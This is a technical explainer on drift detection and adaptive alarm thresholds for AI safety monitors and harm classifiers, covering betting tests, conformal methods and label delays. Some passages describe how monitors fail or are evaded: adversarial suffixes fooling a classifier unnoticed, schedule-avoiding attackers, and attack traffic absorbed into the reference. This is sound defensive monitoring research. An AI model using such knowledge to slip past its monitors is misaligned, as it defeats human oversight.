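With δ = 5%, the test raises a drift alarm when the wealth reaches 20. To see why the bound holds, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Quitting can't make a fair game profitable, so the gambler's expected wealth at any later time is still at most 1. But if the probability of having reached 20 by then is p, the expected wealth is at least 20p. So p is at most 1/20, however long the stream runs. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee *time-uniform*. The software described in GLIDE's *Monitors* documentation page tracks deployed AI systems and uses the same inequality to let an operator look at the results after every batch.

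If the share of runs above 0.5 jumps from 10% to 30% at the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 20 runs. If the share jumps only to 20%, this takes about 110 runs. However, the gambler tends to lose money while the share stays at 10%. After 100 ordinary runs the wealth is down to roughly 0.00006, and a jump to 30% then takes about 84 runs to detect. GLIDE warns of a similar delay in its own monitor, which averages over the entire history, and suggests averaging only recent batches when sensitivity to new drift matters.

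Leong tried a version that starts a new bet at every step and keeps the latest 50 running. Each additional bet could raise a false drift alarm, so the wealth required to trigger an alarm rises from 20 to 1,000. Even then, the guarantee against false alarms covers at most 50 steps.

Ville's inequality also requires the true average score, μ₀. In Leong's simulations, the ordinary betting test raised false drift alarms in at most 0.8% of streams when it used μ₀, and in up to 4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 scores.

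### Drift detection on four safety classifiers

Leong tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector on four classifiers that score prompts for harm, so here a case is one prompt. Two are small models based on DeBERTa, a text encoder, and the others are the language models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream has 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful passages placed in long conversations, jailbreaks from public collections, or harmful prompts with a suffix optimized to fool a classifier. The four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds give 800 streams.

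All 800 streams containing a change set off a drift alarm at some point. Leong counts a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and a paired stream with no change set off no alarm. Of the 800 streams, 694 (86.8%) met this criterion. The other 106 failed because of false drift alarms, not missed changes. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Across both window lengths, average delays ranged from 23.5 prompts for one DeBERTa classifier on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish. False drift alarms occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier, but those streams overlapped with the calibration streams, so these aren't held-out rates.

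The betting test has the better guarantee, but it was slower on average when Leong gave both detectors the same 500 reference scores. Its average delay was 35.7 prompts, compared with 27.5 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Leong cautions that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of lost accuracy. The streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that works perfectly should show a jump in scores. The long-conversation streams show that the alarms have little to do with harm. Leong's software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in two thirds of them, yet the detector still succeeded on 143 of 160 streams.

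He also tried 22 harmful prompts that an optimizer had altered until one of the DeBERTa classifiers scored them as safe. This time the classifier really was failing, and the drift detector missed it in 38 of 40 trials. The sample is small, and truncation removed the suffix from four of the prompts, but the result is to be expected because the distribution of scores barely changes when dangerous cases score like safe ones.

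Harmless variety in prompts can also cause false alarms. Leong mixed safe prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, and ran them through one DeBERTa classifier. The drift detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because each source has its own pattern of scores. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Operators who calibrate a drift detector on uniform benchmark data should expect the same problem.

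Small changes are hard to detect. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector detected the shift in 80% of streams only when shifted prompts made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of deviations much as CURA does, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. On mixed traffic, though, CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run, while its results hardly changed in another run of the same experiment, and Leong did not reconcile the two. Dangerous runs make up 0.2% of the invoice company's traffic, so even if they became ten times as common, they would still be rarer than the shifted prompts at any level tested in the simulation.

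### Drift monitors with a matched false-alarm allowance

Sandoval and Topcu's drift monitor uses more than the classifier's score. They trained *probes*, small, simple models that take the internal state of the classifier, Llama Guard 3, as input and estimate whether each of its verdicts is wrong under the operator's own policy. The monitor counts doubtful verdicts separately for the cases (each a prompt with its response) that the classifier passed and those it blocked.

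The researchers compared this monitor with two others on 100 simulated attack campaigns, covering ten categories of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. Each campaign starts with 2,000 clean items, then the share of items from the new category rises steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They set each monitor's cutoff so that at most 30% of clean streams would trigger a false drift alarm.

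| Drift monitor | Campaigns detected | Median attack rate at first alarm | Alarms on 90 clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful-verdict counts | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC, an accuracy estimate based on confidence | not reported | not reported | 90 |

The doubtful-verdict monitor was quicker than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector, but its actual false-alarm rate was 16%, compared with zero, even though both were allowed the same rate. A looser cutoff might have let the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector catch up, so the table doesn't show that the learned signal is better. The evidence is also limited because the 90 clean streams are reshuffles of a single stream. ATC raised a false alarm every time because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in its calibration data to 7.3% in the clean traffic that followed.

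Neither successful monitor was quick in absolute terms. By the time the attack rate on this schedule reaches 11.5%, about 420 items from the new category have arrived, and by the time it reaches 13.4%, about 570 have.

The separate counts also suggest what kind of error is growing. All 100 campaigns mainly caused misses, and every first alarm came from the passed items. Sandoval and Topcu also built two campaigns from harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocks, and in those every first alarm came from the blocked items. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can't make this distinction. However, the probes need labelled examples for training, and a change that doesn't alter the counts will go undetected.

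### Tracking errors instead of scores

An operator who can label some deployment cases can test for lost accuracy directly. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a monitor that raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

where L is a time-uniform lower bound on the average error so far in deployment, U is an upper bound on the error before deployment, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If the two bounds fail with probabilities of at most 17.5% and 2.5%, the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 20%. The cases must be independent, but the data can change in any way.

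For the invoice company, this would work for false alarms but hardly at all for misses. If reviewers judged 200 randomly chosen runs a month, nearly all would be safe, and a dangerous run would appear about once every two and a half months.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extended the method to image classifiers that keep retraining themselves on unlabelled data, without needing deployment labels. They take the share of deployment cases on which the model is unsure and subtract the share of calibration cases on which it was unsure but right. After scaling, the difference gives a lower bound on the deployment error, provided that the model isn't unsure but right much more often than it was during calibration. The model's confidence only has to rank wrong answers below right ones, and need not be accurate as a probability.

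On heavily corrupted images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all the self-retraining methods, and it did not go off on uncorrupted images. However, the method relies on an assumption in place of labels, and confirming that assumption requires labels. In the 2025 experiments, the assumption failed throughout the stream in only one setting, an unadapted model on heavily corrupted images, which is the setting most like a frozen safety monitor. The method would also be a poor fit for a monitor that no longer ranks unsafe cases above safe ones.

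### Keep, refreeze or adapt

A drift alarm is a reason to collect labels. Suppose one goes off after the March upgrade. The company's reviewers judge randomly chosen runs of the new agent until they have 300 safe ones, and the company compares the scores of these runs with the old threshold of 0.60. If about 12 raise false alarms, as before, the company can keep the threshold, because the change in scores hasn't affected false alarms much. If 33 do, the false alarm rate is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9% to 15.0%, and the threshold no longer meets the 5% target.

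The company can then calibrate a new threshold on the 300 runs, so that at most 14 of them score above it, and freeze the new threshold. It will need more safe runs for a new held-out test. It should also use whatever recent dangerous runs it has to check that the monitor still scores dangerous runs above safe ones.

Reweighting the old calibration cases can correct for a change in traffic without new labels, provided that runs of each type behave as they did before and the weights are right. For example, if runs with foreign suppliers were 10% of the calibration set and are 40% of traffic now, each one gets a weight of 4 and every other run gets a weight of two thirds. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the safety classifiers' internal representations. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated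 old and new prompts perfectly. It therefore scored every old prompt as equally unlike the new traffic, so all of them got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect.

Leong used the weights to choose sets of possible labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. For Llama Guard on jailbreaks, the sets contained it about 54% of the time without reweighting and 56% with it, and the procedure gave no warning that reweighting had barely helped. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before reweighting raised the figure to 88.5%. All of the calibration prompts were harmless and all of the new ones were harmful, a change that reweighting isn't designed to handle. The recovery figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary drift, though the collapse of the weights doesn't depend on this change.

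Labelling takes more work but lets the operator test the monitor's performance. In Sandoval and Topcu's simulated deployment, each drift alarm led to an audit of 300 labelled items, with up to three more audits if needed, and checking the result took another 300. They retrained the probes instead of moving a threshold, and accepted the new probes if recall and over-blocking stayed within five percentage points of their earlier levels. The process succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, and the median number of labels used across all 100 was 600. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes, so passing the check often meant that performance was still acceptable rather than that retraining had repaired anything.

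Each new reference also changes what counts as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns in which every accepted repair added the latest attack category to the reference traffic. In the longest sequence, attack material made up 54% of the reference after four repairs, and the fifth campaign never set off an alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could confirm whether that campaign did any harm.

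The company could also use a rule that updates q after every run. The threshold would then start adjusting to a change without the company having to wait for a drift alarm and a new calibration set.

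## What is guaranteed when the threshold adapts

The simplest rule for updating the threshold after every case is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where e is 1 if the case raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate and η is the step size. Suppose the company wants 10% of its runs to raise an alarm (α = 0.1) and sets η to 0.05. Each alarm then raises q by 0.045, and each quiet run lowers it by 0.005. One alarm cancels nine quiet runs, so q stays level over time only if one run in ten raises an alarm.

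Here are five invented runs, starting from the old threshold of 0.60:

| Run | Threshold before | Score | Alarm? | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.35 | No | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.62 | No | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.635 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.680 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.41 | No | 0.675 |

A fixed threshold of 0.60 would have flagged run 3. The adaptive one didn't, because the alarm on run 2 had just raised it.

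This rule counts every alarm, true or false, so α is a target for the overall alarm rate. It would be a target for the false-alarm rate if the company updated q only after safe runs, but that requires knowing which runs are safe. At a 10% alarm rate, the company's 10,000 monthly runs produce about 1,000 alarms, of which at most 20 can come from dangerous runs.

### Adding up the updates

Over the five runs, q rose by 0.075. The alarm count alone gives the same figure. There were two alarms, the target allows half an alarm in five runs, and the surplus of 1.5 times the step size of 0.05 is 0.075. This works for any number of runs. If A is the number of alarms in the first N cases, adding up the updates gives

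$$q_{N+1} - q_1 = \eta\,(A - \alpha N), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{N} - \alpha = \frac{q_{N+1}-q_1}{\eta N}.$$

The left side of the second equation is the gap between the actual alarm rate and the target. If q stays within a limited range, the numerator on the right is bounded while the denominator grows, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

The range of q is limited because the range of the scores is. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no score can exceed a threshold of 1, so once q gets there, every case is quiet and lowers it. An alarm can therefore lift q to 1.045 at most. Once q is below 0, every case raises an alarm and pushes it back up, so it can't fall below −0.005. The range is 1.05 wide, or 1 + η, which gives

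$$\left|\frac{A}{N}-\alpha\right| \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta N} = \frac{21}{N}.$$

The number of alarms is never more than 21 away from a tenth of the number of runs. After 210 runs, the alarm rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so the bound doesn't rule out twice the company's target until about then. After 2,100 runs the rate must be within one percentage point of 10%, and after a month's 10,000 runs it must be within 0.21 points.

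The derivation assumes nothing about where the scores came from. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) stress that the result involves no probability and holds for every sequence of bounded scores. The guarantee therefore still holds if the company upgrades its agent in March, or even if an attacker chooses each score after seeing q. If the attacker kept every score just below q, the threshold would drop until it was below 0, and the next run would raise an alarm.

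*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), a robotics paper, states the bound for the sum over any window of consecutive cases. For the company, the limit of 21 therefore applies to any week as well as to the whole period since launch.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* calls the guarantee an accounting identity. It follows from the update rule and would hold even if the scores were random numbers.

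### Adaptive conformal inference

The guarantee comes from a prediction method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). Each day, a forecaster gives a set of plausible answers and then learns the right one. An error, which corresponds to an alarm, is a set that leaves out the right answer. Each error makes the next set larger, and each success makes it slightly smaller.

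Their method, *adaptive conformal inference*, doesn't move q directly. It moves a working error level and then reads the threshold off past scores:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

If the working level is 8%, the threshold is the value that 8% of the past scores exceed. The step size, γ, applies to the level instead of the threshold. Because the level stays roughly between 0 and 1, the long-run guarantee holds even for scores with no upper limit. But when the level falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, and the monitor would raise no alarm on the next case, however high its score.

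Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, with a 10% error target and γ = 0.005. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's error rate varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of error. A non-adaptive version also recomputed its threshold from the latest 1,250 trading days, but kept the working level at 10%. Its error rate strayed far from the target, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the four stocks in the main comparison from a set of twelve because the non-adaptive version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

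These results only partly apply to safety monitors. A forecaster's user cares how often it is right, and a 10% error rate means it is right 90% of the time. But a monitor with a 10% alarm rate might be catching every dangerous run or none of them.

Gibbs and Candès also argue that the finite bound can't be improved much without assumptions about the starting point. Suppose the company starts q at 0.6 but 10% of its runs score above 0.9. The threshold has to climb by 0.3, which takes six more alarms than the target allows, since 0.3/0.05 = 6. The rule can't avoid those six extra alarms if the company doesn't know where to start.

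### The two guarantees side by side

Without assumptions about the data, there is no useful bound on the chance that the next case raises an alarm. The next score could be above any threshold the company chooses, unless the threshold is so high that no run can raise an alarm. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) gives this as the reason for seeking a guarantee on average over time instead.

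The table compares a fixed threshold that the company calibrated by conformal risk control with the update rule above. Both have a 10% target, and each week has about 2,333 runs.

| | Fixed threshold, in-expectation guarantee | Adaptive threshold, long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The calibration set and the next case | Nothing |
| What is averaged over | Possible calibration sets and new safe cases | The cases in one actual sequence |
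| What is assumed | Safe deployment cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Scores lie between 0 and 1, and every case updates q |
| The next case | If safe, it has at most a 10% chance of an alarm, averaged over calibration sets | No guarantee |
| One week | The expected false-alarm rate is at most 10%, but the actual rate can be higher | The alarm rate is between 9.1% and 10.9% |
| One user group | No guarantee | No guarantee |

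The adaptive guarantee is much tighter over a week and needs much weaker assumptions, but it applies to the number of past alarms. As with a fixed threshold, one group of runs may account for most of the alarms. Giving each group its own threshold would give each its own bound, but each group would also have to wait for its own updates. For a type of supplier dispute that occurs 50 times a month, 210 updates take more than four months.

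A different kind of adaptive threshold does give a guarantee for each run. If the company recomputes q before every run from all the safe runs so far, and the runs are exchangeable, each new safe run has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that false alarms on different runs are also independent of each other. With a frozen threshold they aren't independent, because an unlucky calibration set raises the chance of a false alarm on every later run. Recomputing q this way doesn't preserve these guarantees if the agent changes.

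*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that if the update rule uses a constant step size, the threshold never settles, even on a stable stream of independent cases. The threshold will infinitely often be so high that no case can raise an alarm, and infinitely often so low that every case does. For example, if q is 0.97 and a run scores 0.98, the alarm lifts q to 1.015, and the next four runs can't raise an alarm whatever their scores. The theorem doesn't give the frequency of such episodes, which could be very rare when the steps are small.

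### An alarm on every tenth run

A monitor could ignore the logs and raise an alarm on every 10th run. Its alarm count would always be within one of a tenth of the runs, so it would meet the company's target more closely than the update rule is guaranteed to. Like the update rule, it would need no assumptions about the data. In a typical month it would raise 1,000 alarms and catch 2 of the 20 dangerous runs, as long as dangerous runs were no more likely than others to fall on a scheduled alarm. An attacker who knew the schedule could avoid it completely.

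Researchers know this problem well. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor that meets the same bound on any data by switching between the empty set and the set of all answers. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline in its experiments. Its predictions are useless, even though it meets its target exactly at the end of each cycle.

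Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the weakness as measuring how far the average chance of an alarm is from the target, instead of measuring the gap for each run and averaging those gaps. Suppose the target is 10%, and a run has no chance of raising an alarm in January and a 20% chance in February. With equal numbers of runs in each month, the average chance is 10%, which matches the target even though every run was ten points away from it. For the monitor that flags every tenth run, the chance of an alarm is 0% on nine runs and 100% on the tenth, so the average gap is 18 points.

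Their measure adds up the expected gap at each case, given the past. If this total grows more slowly than the number of cases, the long-run rate also approaches its target, but the reverse isn't true. Even a perfect result on this measure would leave a safety monitor's detection rate unknown.

### A year of silence

Suppose a monitor raises no alarms for a year, or 120,000 runs. The company then upgrades its agent, and the monitor raises an alarm on each of the next 13,333 runs, all of them safe, over about 40 days. By the end, it has raised an alarm on 10% of all runs (13,333 of 133,333). A guarantee that only concerns the long-run average doesn't rule this out.

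Whether the update rule can produce such a year depends on its step size. With η = 0.05, the monitor can stay silent for at most 210 runs and raise at most 23 alarms in a row. But suppose η is 1/12,000, q starts at 1, and every run in the first year scores 0. Each quiet run lowers q by 1/120,000, so q reaches 0 at the end of the year. If every run after the upgrade scores 1, the monitor raises about 13,333 alarms in a row before the threshold returns to 1, because each alarm raises q by only 0.000075.

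The example is extreme, but it illustrates a real tradeoff. Larger steps give a stronger bound on how far the alarm count can stray from its target, but they also make the threshold jump around more.

| Step size η | Largest possible gap between the alarm count and 10% of cases | Longest possible silence | Typical variation in the next run's chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 alarms | 210 runs | 4.7 points |
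| 0.01 | 101 alarms | 1,010 runs | 2.1 points |
| 0.001 | 1,001 alarms | 10,010 runs | 0.7 points |

The last column, calculated from a formula in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, gives an approximate standard deviation for a stable stream whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With η = 0.05, the chance that the next run raises an alarm is typically between about 5% and 15%.

### Guarantees over shorter intervals

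The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which the operator seldom knows. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run several copies of their method in parallel, each with its own step size, and give more weight to the copies that have done well recently. They acknowledge the objection that their original method might reach its target only because errors in one direction cancel errors in the other, and they report evidence that the newer version doesn't do this.

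To judge which copy is doing well, they use the *quantile loss*. For a threshold q and a score s, it is

$$\ell(q,s)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(s-q) & \text{if } s>q,\\ \alpha\,(q-s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average loss is lowest when a share α of the scores lies above q. The basic update rule is gradient descent on this loss, so each step moves q in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the latest case. *Regret* is the total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. A monitor can flag every tenth run by switching q between the two ends of the scale. This satisfies the bound on the alarm rate but can produce high regret, so a regret bound rules it out.

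Gibbs and Candès obtain small regret on all intervals of one chosen length. Bhatnagar and colleagues extend this to all lengths at once by starting a new copy of an updating rule at every step and giving each copy a limited lifetime. A copy started after the March upgrade uses no data from before it, so old data doesn't slow its adjustment.

They tested their method on 4,227 series of daily data, with 120 predictions per series and a 10% error target. With one of the three forecasting models, a threshold recomputed from all past errors gave an error rate of about 40%, and the worst stretch of 20 predictions was on average 61 percentage points off target. With the new method, the overall error rate was 13% and the worst stretch was on average 17 points off. Much of that remaining gap could be chance, since even an exactly calibrated method would usually have a stretch of 20 at least ten points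 off. Applying the parallel-step-size method directly to the threshold did nearly as well, at 21 points.

Low regret doesn't guarantee the right alarm rate, so Bhatnagar and colleagues prove the two separately. Their guarantee for the error rate on every interval also requires assumptions about the score distribution and how much it varies within the interval.

### Shrinking the steps

Another refinement makes the steps smaller over time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that if the data are stable and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the value that a share α of the scores exceeds. The chance of an alarm on each new case then approaches the target, which a constant step size can't achieve. The guarantee for arbitrary data survives in a weaker form. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap after N cases is at most

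$$\frac{1+\eta_1}{\eta_N N}.$$

The last step size, η_N, is in the denominator, so shrinking the steps loosens the bound. Suppose the step after t runs is 0.05/t^0.6. The company would then need about 640,000 runs, more than five years' worth, before the bound ruled out an alarm rate of twice the target. If the first step were 1 instead of 0.05, about 1,800 runs would be enough, but the first few alarms would move the threshold from one end of the scale to the other.

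Small steps also make the monitor slow to respond when the agent changes. The operator can reset the steps to a larger size without losing the guarantee, provided that resets become rare relative to the number of cases and the steps don't shrink too fast. But the operator then has to notice that something has changed, which again requires the drift detectors used with a fixed threshold.

Liang and colleagues combine the two. Their method holds the threshold fixed for a round of cases and checks whether errors are accumulating faster or slower than they should. If no drift alarm goes off, the next round is three times as long and uses a threshold computed from the round before. If an alarm does go off, the method starts again with short rounds. For independent data, the total gap grows as slowly as any method could achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

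### Forecasting scores and revising old ones

The basic rule adjusts the threshold only after alarms have become too frequent or too rare. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani add a second model that forecasts the next scores, and a stronger correction when the running total of errors gets large. In forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed the true count in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. The new method's intervals, which could draw on errors from other states, missed it in 3. A monitor could use the same idea if its scores rose predictably, for example when invoices pile up at the end of each month. The long-run guarantee holds for any bounded forecasts, even useless ones, so it doesn't show that the forecasting model works.

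*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) addresses a different delay, which arises when a prediction model keeps learning but its old errors come from an earlier version of the model. Jun and Ohn recompute all the errors in the calibration set each time a new observation arrives, then apply adaptive conformal inference to the revised set. Their prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target.

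The recalculation takes little compute only for certain regression models, such as kernel ridge regression, whose errors can be updated without refitting the model for each past case. A safety monitor with a frozen scoring model wouldn't benefit, because its old scores wouldn't change. A monitor that retrains its scoring model could benefit, but if a large language model produced the scores, the operator would have to rerun that model on every stored log.

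### The cost of a tight alarm count

When the data are stable, keeping the alarm count very close to its target makes the threshold less accurate. Suppose the company knows the threshold that exactly 10% of its runs exceed, and keeps q there. It would get 1,000 alarms in an average month, but chance alone would typically move the count by about 30 in either direction. The update rule with η = 0.05 always keeps the count within 21 of the target, and it can only do this by moving q away from the right value. With evenly spread scores, the formula in *The Price of Self-Calibration* gives a typical variation of only 1.3 alarms a month. The formula was accurate to within 3% in that paper's simulations.

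In November 2026, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how large this cost has to be. They require the alarm rate (in their setting, the error rate) after any number of cases T to satisfy

$$\left|\frac{A}{T}-\alpha\right|\le \kappa\,T^{-\beta}$$

for every possible sequence of data. A higher β means a stricter limit, and the update rule with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1. They then suppose that the data are in fact independent and stable, and add up how far the chance of an alarm on each case lies from the target. The smallest total that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to

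$$T^{\max\{1/2,\;\beta\}}.$$

Learning the right threshold from data already produces a total gap that grows like the square root of T, the number of cases. A limit with β of one half or less therefore doesn't make the total gap grow any faster. Above one half, the limit is tighter than the ordinary chance variation in the alarm count, so even a method that knew the right threshold would have to keep departing from it. At β = 1, the total gap grows as fast as T, so the average gap never shrinks to zero.

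The method that achieves this rate recomputes the threshold from all past scores and overrides it only when the next case could break the limit. With κ = 0.5, the limit for the company's 10,000 monthly runs is 315 alarms if β is 0.3. That is about ten times the usual chance variation, so the method would hardly ever override the threshold on stable data. If β is 0.7, the limit is 8 alarms and the method would override the threshold constantly. In simulations of 250,000 cases, repeated 500 times, the growth rates matched the theory, and the overrides barely worsened the results at β = 0.3. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps deviated more from the ideal threshold under the same guarantee.

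The result favors setting a loose limit on the alarm count and relying mostly on ordinary recalibration. However, it concerns growth rates on stable data, and Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the chance of an error near its target when the data drift. The overrides would also be a problem for a safety monitor. In prediction, when one more error would break the limit, the method outputs the set of all possible answers, which is uninformative but can't be wrong. The equivalent for a monitor is to suppress the next alarm, even if the run's score is 1.

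Stricter limits make this worse. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a limit under which, after any number of cases t, there can have been at most t/10 errors, rounded down. The paper measures how much this limit enlarges the prediction sets and finds that some increase is unavoidable. If the company applied the same limit to alarms, its monitor couldn't flag any of the first nine runs.

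## Which cases and labels move the threshold

The *all-runs rule* updates q after every run and holds the alarm rate near 10%. The *safe-only rule* updates q only after safe runs and holds the false-alarm rate near 10%. Under this second rule, the number of false alarms differs from 10% of the number of safe runs by at most 21.

In an ordinary month the two behave almost identically, because 99.8% of the company's runs are safe. They differ when danger becomes common. With π as the share of dangerous runs, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the all-runs rule enforces

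$$\pi D + (1-\pi)F \approx \alpha,$$

so in the long run D can't be much higher than α/π. If 30% of runs are dangerous and α is 10%, the monitor can catch only about a third of them, even if it ranks every dangerous run above every safe one.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 for safe runs and between 0.6 and 1 for dangerous runs. A wave of forged supplier emails then raises the share of dangerous runs from 0.2% to 30%, without changing either distribution of scores. The table shows where each rule's threshold settles, ignoring its jumps from run to run.

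| Dangerous share | Update rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | All runs | 0.72 | 9.9% | 70% |
| 0.2% | Safe runs only | 0.72 | 10% | 70% |
| 30% | All runs | 0.87 | 0% | 33% |
| 30% | Safe runs only | 0.72 | 10% | 70% |

In every 1,000 runs during the wave, 300 are dangerous. The all-runs rule catches 100 of them and the safe-only rule catches 210, the same number that a threshold frozen at 0.72 would have caught. The all-runs rule does worse than no adaptation here because it counts the extra true alarms as excess and raises q to remove them.

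The all-runs rule is still useful because it needs no labels and caps the reviewers' workload at about 100 logs per 1,000 runs, whereas the safe-only rule would send them 280 during the wave. But a company that uses the all-runs rule can't claim to have controlled its false-alarm rate.

### The comparison on robots

The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* uses the safe-only rule, where an episode is safe if the robot completed its task. The threshold changes only after a success, when the monitor applies the update rule to the episode's highest score. With the same step size and target as the company's, the false-alarm rate after N successes is within 21/N of the target, even though the scoring model keeps learning.

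On the simulated tasks used to design the monitor, the study compared this with updating after every episode:

| Episodes that move the threshold | False-alarm rate | Share of failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.005 | 0.294 |
| Successes only | 0.082 | 0.941 |

If the all-episodes version met its 10% alarm target, these rates imply that about a third of the episodes failed. Nearly all of its alarms would then have been on failed episodes, but the target allowed too few alarms to catch every failure.

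The 0.941 includes alarms near the end of an episode, so it isn't good evidence that the monitor gives useful warnings. Failed episodes in these simulations run until the time limit, so a simple clock would have flagged every failure at a false-alarm rate of 0.101. The comparison between the update rules is still fair because both used the same scores.

The safe-only rule learns slowly when successes are rare. With both the lighting and the objects changed, 78% of the recorded episodes on these tasks failed. A block of 60 such episodes contains about 13 successes, so even if every success triggered a false alarm, the total would stay below a limit of 21. Across the study's test suites, false-alarm rates under this double change were 0.19 to 0.37.

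### Labels that arrive late

A robot's outcome is usually known when the episode ends, but the invoice company has to wait for its reviewers. Suppose the reviewers judge every run but take three days, and the agent completes another 1,000 runs in that time.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a rule that handles a fixed delay by splitting the stream. With a delay of five cases, the result of case 1 sets the level for case 6, case 2 sets it for case 7, and so on. This produces five interleaved sequences, each updated by the ordinary rule with no delay. The long-run guarantee still holds, but the possible gaps add up across sequences. With 1,000 sequences, the company's limit would grow from 21 alarms to 21,000, and it would take 210,000 safe runs, or 21 months, to rule out a false-alarm rate of twice the target.

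Keeping one threshold and applying each update when its label arrives gives a much tighter bound. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves for a related method that delays of up to D rounds multiply only the part of the bound that comes from the step size. The same argument gives the company a limit of 20 + D alarms, which is 1,020 for D = 1,000.

Even so, the threshold can overshoot badly. Suppose the threshold q is 0.7 when an upgrade makes every safe run score 0.9. About 1,000 runs raise false alarms before the first label for them arrives. After five labels, q is above 0.9 and the false alarms stop, but about 1,000 more labels have yet to arrive, and each raises q by 0.045. The threshold climbs to about 46, although scores can't exceed 1, and the monitor raises no alarms for about 10,000 runs, or a month. The false-alarm rate over the whole period is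 then close to the promised 10%. A step size 1,000 times smaller would prevent most of the overshoot, but the false alarms would continue for more than two weeks.

El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a label delay depends on how long past information stays relevant. A three-day delay may be harmless if changes last for months, but it makes the labels useless against attack campaigns that last two days. In their simulations, the ratio of the delay to how long information stayed relevant explained performance well when each forecast error carried over a fixed share of the last one. It explained overall performance less well when the errors had bursts of volatility or switched between hidden regimes.

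An operator may also be unable to track every case awaiting a label. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats choosing which cases to track, and for how long, as part of the same design problem as setting the threshold.

### Labels that are wrong

Reviewers and language models used as judges both make mistakes. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies a predictor that is sometimes told wrongly whether its last prediction set missed the right answer. The paper's bound on the long-run error has the usual term, which shrinks over time, and two more that need not shrink. One depends on the difference between the number of false reports of misses and the number of false reports of successes. The other allows for the threshold drifting out of range.

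Random mistakes don't cancel out, because a predictor with a 10% error target has about nine successes to misreport for every miss. If 4% of all reports are flipped at random, the reported error rate settles at 10% when the true rate is

$$\frac{0.10-0.04}{1-2\times 0.04} = 6.5\%.$$

In an image-classification experiment, Wang and colleagues found that more flipped reports led to larger prediction sets, which contained the right answer more often than intended. This makes a predictor too cautious, but the equivalent effect in a monitor is a threshold that is too high, so the monitor misses more danger.

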